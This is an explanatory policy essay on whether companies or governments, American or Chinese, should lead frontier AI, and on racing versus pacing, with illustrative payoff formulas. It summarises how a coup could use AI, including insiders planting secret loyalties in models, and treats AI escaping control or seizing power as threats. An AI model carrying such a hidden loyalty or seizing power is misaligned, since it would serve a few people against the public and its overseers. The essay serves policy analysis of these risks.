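The US and Chinese governments both pay for AI research. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, builds AI for science at the US Energy Department's laboratories, and the Chinese government backs several research institutes. Either government could also have a secret project, though it would struggle to hide the data centre from satellites.

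### How far Beijing directs private companies

DeepSeek and Alibaba are private companies, but the Communist Party has several ways to control them. A 2017 law requires every organisation to help with state intelligence work. State bodies took 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance in 2021 and Alibaba in 2023, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. If Shih is right, the party also has someone inside DeepSeek who can shut its systems down.

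In 2026 Beijing focused on keeping people and technology in the country. It restricted foreign travel for leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It then told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The government also ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up.

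Chinese officials want similar control over models. In July they met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best models, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using one over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with state television that is cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

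All these measures control what leaves China. They are much weaker evidence that officials decide what DeepSeek researches or how fast it trains. But a government that can stop an engineer's children from going abroad could probably also put the engineer to work on a state project. A Chinese company's lead could therefore quickly become the state's lead. An American company can openly refuse its government, so whether a company or the government holds the lead matters more in the United States.

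### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons tested that independence. The Pentagon had wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each refusal. He argued that surveillance law has not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

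The department threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. It also threatened to force the company to remove its restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the department was treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. In March the department applied the label, cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that other agencies could still buy from Anthropic.

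The government's best argument is that voters can remove the politicians who decide how the country fights, but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think-tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes part of military systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations".

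Anthropic's reply is strongest on surveillance. If the law allows something only because Congress never imagined that a machine could do it, voters have not really approved it. The company's veto also covered only its own product, and the Pentagon was free to buy another. Congress could settle the matter by deciding what the military may do with AI, so that neither side would need to rely on a contract.

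Anthropic sued under both laws the department had used, and got opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had acted illegally. She wrote that it wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that only its actions counted, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer,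 explains that the majority considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly is not the kind of risk the law covers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

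Anthropic refused its government and survived, raising a record sum on the stock market in November. But it lost all its Pentagon contracts as a result, which gives other companies a reason to comply. If the government ran the only AI project in the United States, there would be no independent company that could refuse its demands.

### Accountability and early release

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei discusses the danger from authoritarian governments and then writes that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, are that these companies control large data centres, know better than anyone how to use frontier models, and in some cases could manipulate the hundreds of millions of people they talk to every day. As the chief executive of an AI company, he has little to gain from making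 this point, which makes it more credible, though he has not concluded that his own company should stop.

A president answers to voters, and Congress can hold hearings or refuse funding. A company's chief executive answers to a board, to shareholders who mostly want profit, and to courts. But voters can't punish a government for something it has classified, while a company's customers, rivals and former employees often reveal what it does.

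OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not keep him out when so many people had money at stake. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold it to its mission, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the industry should go further. Nobody yet knows whether the trust would win a similar dispute.

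A government has less reason than a company to release a model early. Companies earn money from releases, which is one reason some have hurried their safety tests. A state project could test for as long as its leaders allowed, but a government may also keep secret something the public needs to know.

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service, reportedly knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and used it to break into foreign computers. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. The thieves published the tools in April 2017, and a month later North Korean hackers used the flaw in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to help the makers of Firefox fix security flaws in their browser. A company usually gains from helping its customers fix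 such flaws, while a spy agency may lose a way into foreign computers. On this point it is safer for a company to hold the lead, as long as it doesn't sell the same model to hackers.

### Theft, force and the ability to stop

The NSA suffered its loss even though governments can vet staff, guard buildings with soldiers and use their own spies to learn what foreign spies are after. Companies hire quickly and want their researchers to share ideas, which makes secrets harder to protect. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury later convicted him.

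The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, failed to keep its secret despite having military security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Governments probably still protect secrets better than companies on average, but a government could set security standards for companies and help them resist foreign spies without owning the laboratory.

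Governments have a near-monopoly on force, because only they may lawfully keep armies and police. Some people therefore find it reassuring to leave superintelligence with a company, since different institutions would then control the AI and the army. Others reply that a company with a decisive advantage would soon have force of its own and would not answer to voters.

Amodei mentions a company that did acquire an army, Britain's East India Company. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and it governed much of India. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 but took over its government of India only in 1858, after a large rebellion. Britain thus took 85 years to regain control, and AI may develop far too fast for such a slow response.

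Whoever leads must also be able to stop development. A company can stop its own training within hours but has no authority over its rivals, while a government can stop every laboratory in its territory. Amodei wants the US government to have the power to block models that fail third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with safeguards against political favouritism.

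It is less clear that a government would stop its own project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany wasn't building a bomb, but the project continued. President Nixon did end the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which later signed a treaty against such weapons and secretly expanded its own programme. But Nixon's advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed biological ones. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would find it much harder to stop.

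### A few people seizing power

Coups usually need the cooperation of many people. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, legislators got into the building and voted against the decree, and martial law ended after about six hours. If Yoon had sent machines that obeyed only him, they might have cleared the building.

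*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could let very few people carry out a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty that would remain after the army or the government adopted it. Or a small group could have sole access to a model that is far better than any other at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

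A president is in the best position to fill an army with obedient machines, but a laboratory's staff could most easily hide a loyalty in a model. The Washington judges who ruled against Anthropic were right that whoever trains a model can influence what it will refuse to do. Anthropic had announced its restrictions, but an insider planning a coup would keep that influence secret. Outside auditors could search for hidden loyalties, and rival companies would have the skill to find them and a reason to expose them.

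The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button". He suggests that judges or a legal panel could control an off switch for such weapons. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

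These proposals would help only if the people with the best AI could not ignore them. A company that has capable rivals, and whose government can block its models, is therefore safer than a company or government that nobody can check. Amodei similarly concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control.

### One national project

Some people would put all frontier development into a single American project, similar to the "Manhattan Project" for AI that an official commission recommended to Congress. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the arguments in detail.

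The strongest reason to merge the laboratories is to end racing between them. In Gan's model, fewer laboratories mean a slower and safer takeoff. Forethought agrees that domestic racing would decrease but thinks the benefit may be modest, because teams inside a merged project would still compete and regulation could also slow separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals.

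A merger could also lengthen the lead over China by pooling chips. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months for each doubling of computing power, combining five equal laboratories would add about seven and a half months:

log₂(5) × 3.25 ≈ 7.5 months

China could cancel this gain by merging five equal laboratories of its own. Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the American model. It might even blockade Taiwan, where American companies get most of their advanced chips. The American project could also lose time to bureaucracy and come up with fewer new ideas. If politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to tell the public that the project should pause, even with a long lead.

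The effect on theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would attack sooner and with more resources. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more people and buildings to watch.

Forethought worries most that a single Western project would concentrate power. Without a Western competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Fewer independent experts could detect a secret loyalty in its models. It would also work closely with the president, combining the most capable AI with the government's existing powers. Its founders could require it to share models or accept oversight, but a later government could drop these rules. A company competing for customers would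 have to sell good models even without such rules.

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it stresses that this is uncertain. One reason is that Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the original risk of catastrophe is 10%, the project removes two points of risk and adds five. If the original risk is 50%, it removes ten points and adds five, so it is worthwhile. These numbers are illustrative, but people who expect AI to escape human control have much more reason to accept a single project. Some of them would also welcome its bureaucracy, because they want development to be slow.

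A partial merger might keep some of the benefits. Forethought suggests a central project that does only pre-training and safety tests, then shares models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Alternatively, the country could keep several companies but require them to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. This seems better because it would slow the race between domestic companies without leaving the country with a single supplier.

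### A project shared by several governments

Several governments could instead build AGI together, so that no president or chief executive controlled it alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea. One paper in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

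Forethought has also studied Intelsat as a precedent. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites, with votes in proportion to each country's investment, and the United States began with more than half. An international AGI project on these terms would offer allies limited reassurance because the United States would start with most of the votes. A smaller American share would protect its partners more, but it would also give Washington less reason to give up its lead.

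Amodei would rather have a coalition of democracies in which each country keeps its own AI companies. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, while denying chips to rivals. They would have to reject AI-powered repression, and other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. This would avoid giving one organisation a monopoly, but it would not stop the members' companies from racing each other. Both a shared project and a coalition would still compete with China unless China joined.

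### Whether governments will take over anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He couldn't believe that the government would leave superintelligence to a start-up. If he is right, companies will hold the lead for only another year or two, and people should spend that time designing a good government project.

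Forethought agrees that early planning would make sense if a takeover were inevitable, but doubts that one is. One argument for inevitability is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought answers that a second project can pay for itself as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, because half the revenue would cover the cost. Another argument is that one company will pull so far ahead that it absorbs the rest. The government could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

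That leaves national security. A government that sees AI as a weapon will want a say in how companies build it, but it can get this through contracts and regulation, as it does with the makers of fighter aircraft. In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic and forced two of its models off the market without taking over the company. These actions support the prediction that the government will want more control, but they also show how much of it the government can get without owning a company.

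American law would make a sudden takeover difficult. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. President Wilson had taken over the railways in 1917, but Congress had authorized it by law, and the government returned them to their owners in 1920. A president who wanted the AI companies would probably need Congress to agree, would have to compensate their shareholders, and might still lose many of the researchers. A war or a serious AI accident could persuade Congress to agree quickly.

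Chinese leaders would face fewer obstacles than American leaders to taking over their country's AI laboratories. No Chinese court is likely to stop the Communist Party from merging DeepSeek with Alibaba's laboratory, and the party would have a reason to do it if the US government took over American laboratories.

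## Whether pace and care matter more than who leads

Any leader, whether a company or a government, American or Chinese, will have to control the systems it builds. People who think pace and care matter more than the leader's identity start from this fact. Their argument has three premises:

1. If humans lose control of AI, nobody has won, whoever built it.
2. Racing makes loss of control more likely under every possible leader.
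3. The added risk outweighs the better chance that the preferred leader comes first.

Few people dispute the first premise, since a leader that can't direct a superintelligence can't use it to dominate anyone. Many supporters of racing also accept the second but reject the third, because they think a rival's victory would be terrible enough to justify the gamble. The disagreement is therefore largely about quantities, and people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions.

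### Why a decisive advantage makes racing more dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind most calls to race but argue that they count against racing. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

A rise in AI capabilities fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage would also make loss of control more likely and more harmful. To give a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would have to defeat every other country's armed forces and their AI, which by then would be nearly as advanced. That probably requires capabilities to rise very fast, because a gradual rise would let rivals keep up or intervene in time. But developers would then have little time to learn how to control each new system,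 and methods that worked on one might fail on the next. If they lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it could also destroy the country that built it.

Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is. Their argument also doesn't work against someone who wants an American lead for the sake of markets or ordinary military strength. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could pursue those goals without racing to superintelligence. The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who wants to race because he expects the winner to dominate. He can't argue that the technology is less powerful without weakening his own case for racing.

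They also argue that if Chinese spies can copy the American model, racing gives the United States no lasting lead, and if the spies can't, Beijing has more reason to attack the project before it is finished. A shorter version for general readers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), compares the AI race with the nuclear arms race, which followed the American monopoly on the atomic bomb and brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

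### Whether the two countries are trapped

People often describe competition in AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma in *Against racing to AGI*. They then revise the payoffs because they think a two-sided race is more dangerous, and winning it less rewarding, than supporters of racing believe. All these numbers are illustrative and show what one country gets:

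| Outcome for the country | Prisoner's dilemma | Revised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects a payoff of 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. But that depends on how highly a government values mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to exceed 50%.

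The revised payoffs support restraint less than they seem to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a country gets a payoff of 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not. But against a rival that races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So if the rival might race, and the country can't influence how likely that is, it still does better by racing.

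Their better argument is that a country's choice can influence its rival's. They think the United States and China are not yet in a full race, so if America started racing to beat China, it could cause China to race too. Suppose China would certainly race if America did, and would hold back with probability q if America held back. With the revised payoffs, America gets 1 from racing and expects 3q from holding back, so holding back is better if q exceeds one third. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would make mutual restraint worth more. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race regardless.

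### What haste leaves undone

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI with goals its developers did not intend could seize power. People could use an obedient AI to do the same. A state that feared losing the race could start a war. Rapid disruption could bring down one institution after another until society collapsed. People could gradually hand over decisions to AI, with a sensible reason each time, until humans no longer controlled anything important.

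Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first of these dangers directly. Suppose each of the five had an independent 5% chance of happening, which is an invented figure. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

and a perfect technical solution to the first danger would lower it only to about 19%. The other four also call for laws, treaties and stronger institutions. A company can speed up training by buying more chips, but a legislature can't deliberate ten times as fast because the technology does.

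Technical safety work needs time too. A test that shows a model is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers can't test a control method on a system that doesn't exist, and more capable models can do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human and use it to make later systems safe. This argument is a good objection to stopping permanently at today's level but a weaker one to slowing down, because a developer can study and use each powerful model for longer before building the next.

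*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the argument to the study of international relations. A country that races may lose a war or provoke one, and both risks are familiar from earlier arms races. It may also lose control of the technology, and no earlier weapon could escape control by its own actions. Specialists usually ask which state will dominate the others, but the paper argues that AI itself might be the dominant power. Two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

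Rendall and colleagues also suggest that a country could share its safety methods, which would not require it to slow down. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing safety methods could lower the risk under any leader without changing who leads. But it would be harder where a method also makes a model more useful, because the rival would gain capability as well as safety.

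### The trade-off as a formula

It helps to put the third premise in numbers. Let a safe future under the preferred leader be worth 1 and a catastrophe be worth 0. A safe future under the rival is worth v. Someone who doesn't mind who leads would set v at 1, and someone who thinks the rival's rule would be as bad as a catastrophe would set it at 0. If a policy gives a chance s of avoiding catastrophe and a chance p that the preferred leader comes first, its value is

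s × [p + (1 − p)v]

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula, which reduces to this one if both countries are equally careful and a catastrophe is worth 0.

Suppose that racing gives a 60% chance of safety and a 90% chance that the preferred leader comes first. Pacing raises the chance of safety to 85% but lowers the chance of the preferred leader to 70%. These figures are invented. The two policies are then worth

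racing: 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1v) = 0.54 + 0.06v

pacing: 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3v) = 0.595 + 0.255v

Pacing is worth more than racing unless v is below about −0.28, so the rival's rule would have to be considerably worse than a catastrophe to justify racing. Even someone who thinks the rival's rule would be as bad as a catastrophe should prefer pacing here, because the chance that the preferred leader comes first and keeps control is 59.5% with pacing and 54% with racing.

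The result changes if pacing is less effective. If it raises the chance of safety only to 65%, it is worth

0.65 × (0.7 + 0.3v) = 0.455 + 0.195v

With these figures, racing is better unless v, the value of a future under the rival relative to one under the preferred leader, is above about 0.63. Someone who puts v at 0.5 should therefore prefer racing, whereas with the earlier figures they should have preferred pacing.

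With everything else as in the example, this is how safe pacing must be to do better than racing:

| Value of a safe future under the rival (v) | Chance of safety that pacing must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1, as good as under the preferred leader | 60% |
| 0.5, half as good | 67% |
| 0, as bad as a catastrophe | 77% |
| −0.5, worse than a catastrophe | 93% |
| Below about −0.67 | Even 100% is not enough |

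### How much safety pacing would buy

People who think AI will be easy to control see little to gain from pacing. Suppose they put the chance of safety at 97% with racing and 99% with pacing. If the preferred leader's chance of winning stays at 90% with racing and 70% with pacing, racing is better unless v is above 0.9. They can therefore favour racing without thinking the rival especially bad, and they would be right if their safety estimates were correct.

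Surveys of experts can't settle whether pace and care matter more than who leads. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale, while typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5%. But these estimates don't show how much of the risk a slower pace would remove. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause would remove all of it, which favors pausing.

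The answer also depends on who slows down. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the risk about four times as much as restraint by one laboratory. Advocates of pacing often describe the benefits of joint restraint, while their opponents describe the drawbacks of unilateral restraint. Joint restraint is likely to improve safety more than unilateral restraint does, and to reduce the lead less.

### Whether tyranny could be as bad as extinction

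Some people reject pacing because they put v at or below 0. Permanent tyranny, like extinction, would be irreversible, and if it made most people's lives miserable, it might be worse than extinction.

A government concerned only with its own survival might reason similarly even if the rival's rule would be tolerable for most people. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that is about to complete a superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers Chinese military dominance just as bad as human extinction. The government will go ahead, because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.

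Someone who considers Chinese dominance less bad than extinction might choose differently. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence is as good as a safe American success. Building it is then worth 0.9 and holding back is worth

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v = 0.8 + 0.18v

Holding back is better if v is above about 0.56. A government that sets v at 0 and a citizen who sets it at 0.7 would therefore disagree about whether to hold back, even if they agreed on every probability.

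During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He later said that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and don't rely on it. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials who hold the latter view might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

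A person can believe that tyranny would be worse than extinction and still give v a positive value, because v has to cover everything the rival might do. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the rival's lead would become a permanent tyranny with a value of −1, and that the future would otherwise be worth 0.9. Then

v = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71

In the first example, racing becomes better when v falls to −0.28, which would require about a 62% chance of such a tyranny. Claiming a chance that high is much stronger than claiming that the rival is repressive or that its victory could be disastrous. The claim may be true of some possible rivals, but anyone who relies on it should have to argue for it.

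The formula gives the preferred leader's future a value of 1, but Katzke and Futerman think that even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy. The more likely this is, the smaller the difference between the two leaders, and the closer v comes to 1.

### When care depends on who leads

The formula also assumes that the chance of safety is the same whoever comes first, and this is its weakest assumption. Let a be the chance of safety if the preferred leader comes first and b the chance if the rival does. The value of a policy is then

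p × a + (1 − p) × b × v

Take someone with no preference between the two political systems, so that v is 1. If the preferred leader races, it has a 60% chance of keeping its system safe and a 90% chance of coming first, as before. Suppose that if it slows down alone, its chance of safety rises to 85%, but its lead is so short that its chance of coming first falls to 30%. Then

racing: 0.54 + 0.1b

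pacing alone: 0.255 + 0.7b

Racing is better if b is below 0.475. Someone who cares only about safety could therefore want the more careful country to race, simply because its rival is careless. This argument is a serious problem for the claim that it hardly matters who leads, since the argument doesn't depend on any judgement about democracy or the Communist Party.

Roussel and colleagues find the same problem, which they call "Subversion", in a model where two countries each choose to race or pause. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. In their model, racing gains a country 0.15 on a scale of capability but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that country wins. There is no such risk if a country pauses and still wins.

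With a low level of technological uncertainty (0.1 in their model), their formulas give these results when one country pauses alone:

| Lead of the country that pauses | Its chance of winning | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 12% |
| 0.2, slightly more than racing gains | 62% | 6% |

If both countries raced, the risk would be 15%. A country with a lead can cut that risk by more than half by pausing, even if the follower keeps racing. If it pauses without a lead, the careless country has an 82% chance of winning and the risk falls by only a fifth.

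The model also shows how strongly each country must fear a catastrophe before it will pause. If the two countries are level, the loser gets none of the benefits, and uncertainty is still low, both race when v is below about 0.61 on the scale used here. If v is between 0.61 and 0.90, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 0.90, each will pause whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues assume that a rival's victory is never worse than a catastrophe, so their model leaves out the people who fear tyranny most.

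The country that people want to lead in AI may not be a careful one. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. The White House Accord includes a request that companies check that their models behave as intended, but it sets no limit on speed. If the United States would keep racing no matter how long its lead was, Americans can't justify that lead on the grounds that it could provide time for safety work.

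Rendall and colleagues also worry that the least cautious developer will determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could afford to train a frontier model now, so the number of developers that matter is much smaller. But the same problem arises with only two developers. A careful leader can protect people from its own system, but not from a careless rival's unless it stays ahead, persuades the rival to be careful or finds a way to stop it.

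### What the public prefers

Many Americans say they want AI developers to wait until the technology is safe. Roussel and colleagues cite an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. They also report that about 60% supported the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development. In a YouGov poll that year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and 61% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI posed risks to humanity.

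Roussel and colleagues give neither the full wording nor the sample sizes, and they don't describe any of these questions as mentioning China. A person can want developers to wait and also want the United States to stay ahead, and someone who says yes to waiting may be assuming that Chinese developers would wait too. The answer therefore shows concern about safety, but not how much of the American lead the person would give up for it.

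Roussel and colleagues think that growing concern about loss of control is making a moratorium more plausible. But the polls asked different questions, so the slightly higher figure from 2025 doesn't show that concern has grown. In January 2025, Trump also revoked one of the government actions the paper cites, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

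A more informative poll would describe both sides of the choice. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept a drop from 90% to 70% in the chance of an American lead if the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rose from 60% to 85%. They could ask half the respondents to assume that China would also slow down, and the other half to assume that it wouldn't.

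## Whether the leader can slow down without losing the lead

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American models are about seven months ahead, American developers have about seven months for extra safety work. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep going at the same speed while American ones paused, but much of China's speed comes from following American companies.

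### Amodei's proposal and its opponents

Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries then cooperate worldwide. Outside evaluation takes little time, so it would hardly shorten the lead. A speed limit that binds only American companies would shorten it more, while an agreement that includes China would make having a lead less necessary. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls, because a longer lead would give American companies more time to slow down.

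The usual objection in Washington is that any slowdown helps China. House Speaker Johnson raised it against a moratorium, and Trump told the November summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. But he also said that AI, though "almost completely good," had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it," according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

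After the same trip, Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a more specific reason why American laboratories must stay ahead. He said their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are reportedly using, as UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reported. Defenders with a better model can find flaws before attackers do, as the makers of Firefox did with Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders would keep that model during a pause, but Chinese attackers would gradually catch up with it, so the objection depends on how long the lead would last.

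Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

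Chinese commentators tend to see pacing as containment, and the US government keeps giving them evidence for that view. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry said the new American rules on remote access to computing power were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Amodei supports rules of this kind, though the ministry was not talking about him.

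Other critics think that trying to lengthen the lead speeds up the race, and nobody Qian asked in Washington could say when the lead would be long enough. This is a weakness in Amodei's plan, because chip controls lengthen the lead but also give China a reason to hurry. The objection applies only to seeking a longer lead, and the United States could still use the lead it has to slow down.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

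*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower makes some progress each month through its own research, whatever the leader does. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it adds a lot when the gap is wide and almost nothing when it is narrow.

Suppose the leader is six points ahead on some scale of capability, and both countries gain one point a month. The follower gets 0.2 points from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower still gains about a point in the first month. Once it has closed half the gap, it has half as much left to copy and gains only 0.6 points a month. Near the end it has little but its own research, at 0.2 points a month. With steady research of this kind, the follower catches up after

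(1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + u)

months. Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. In the example δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.133, and u is 4, so the answer is

7.5 × ln 5 ≈ 12 months

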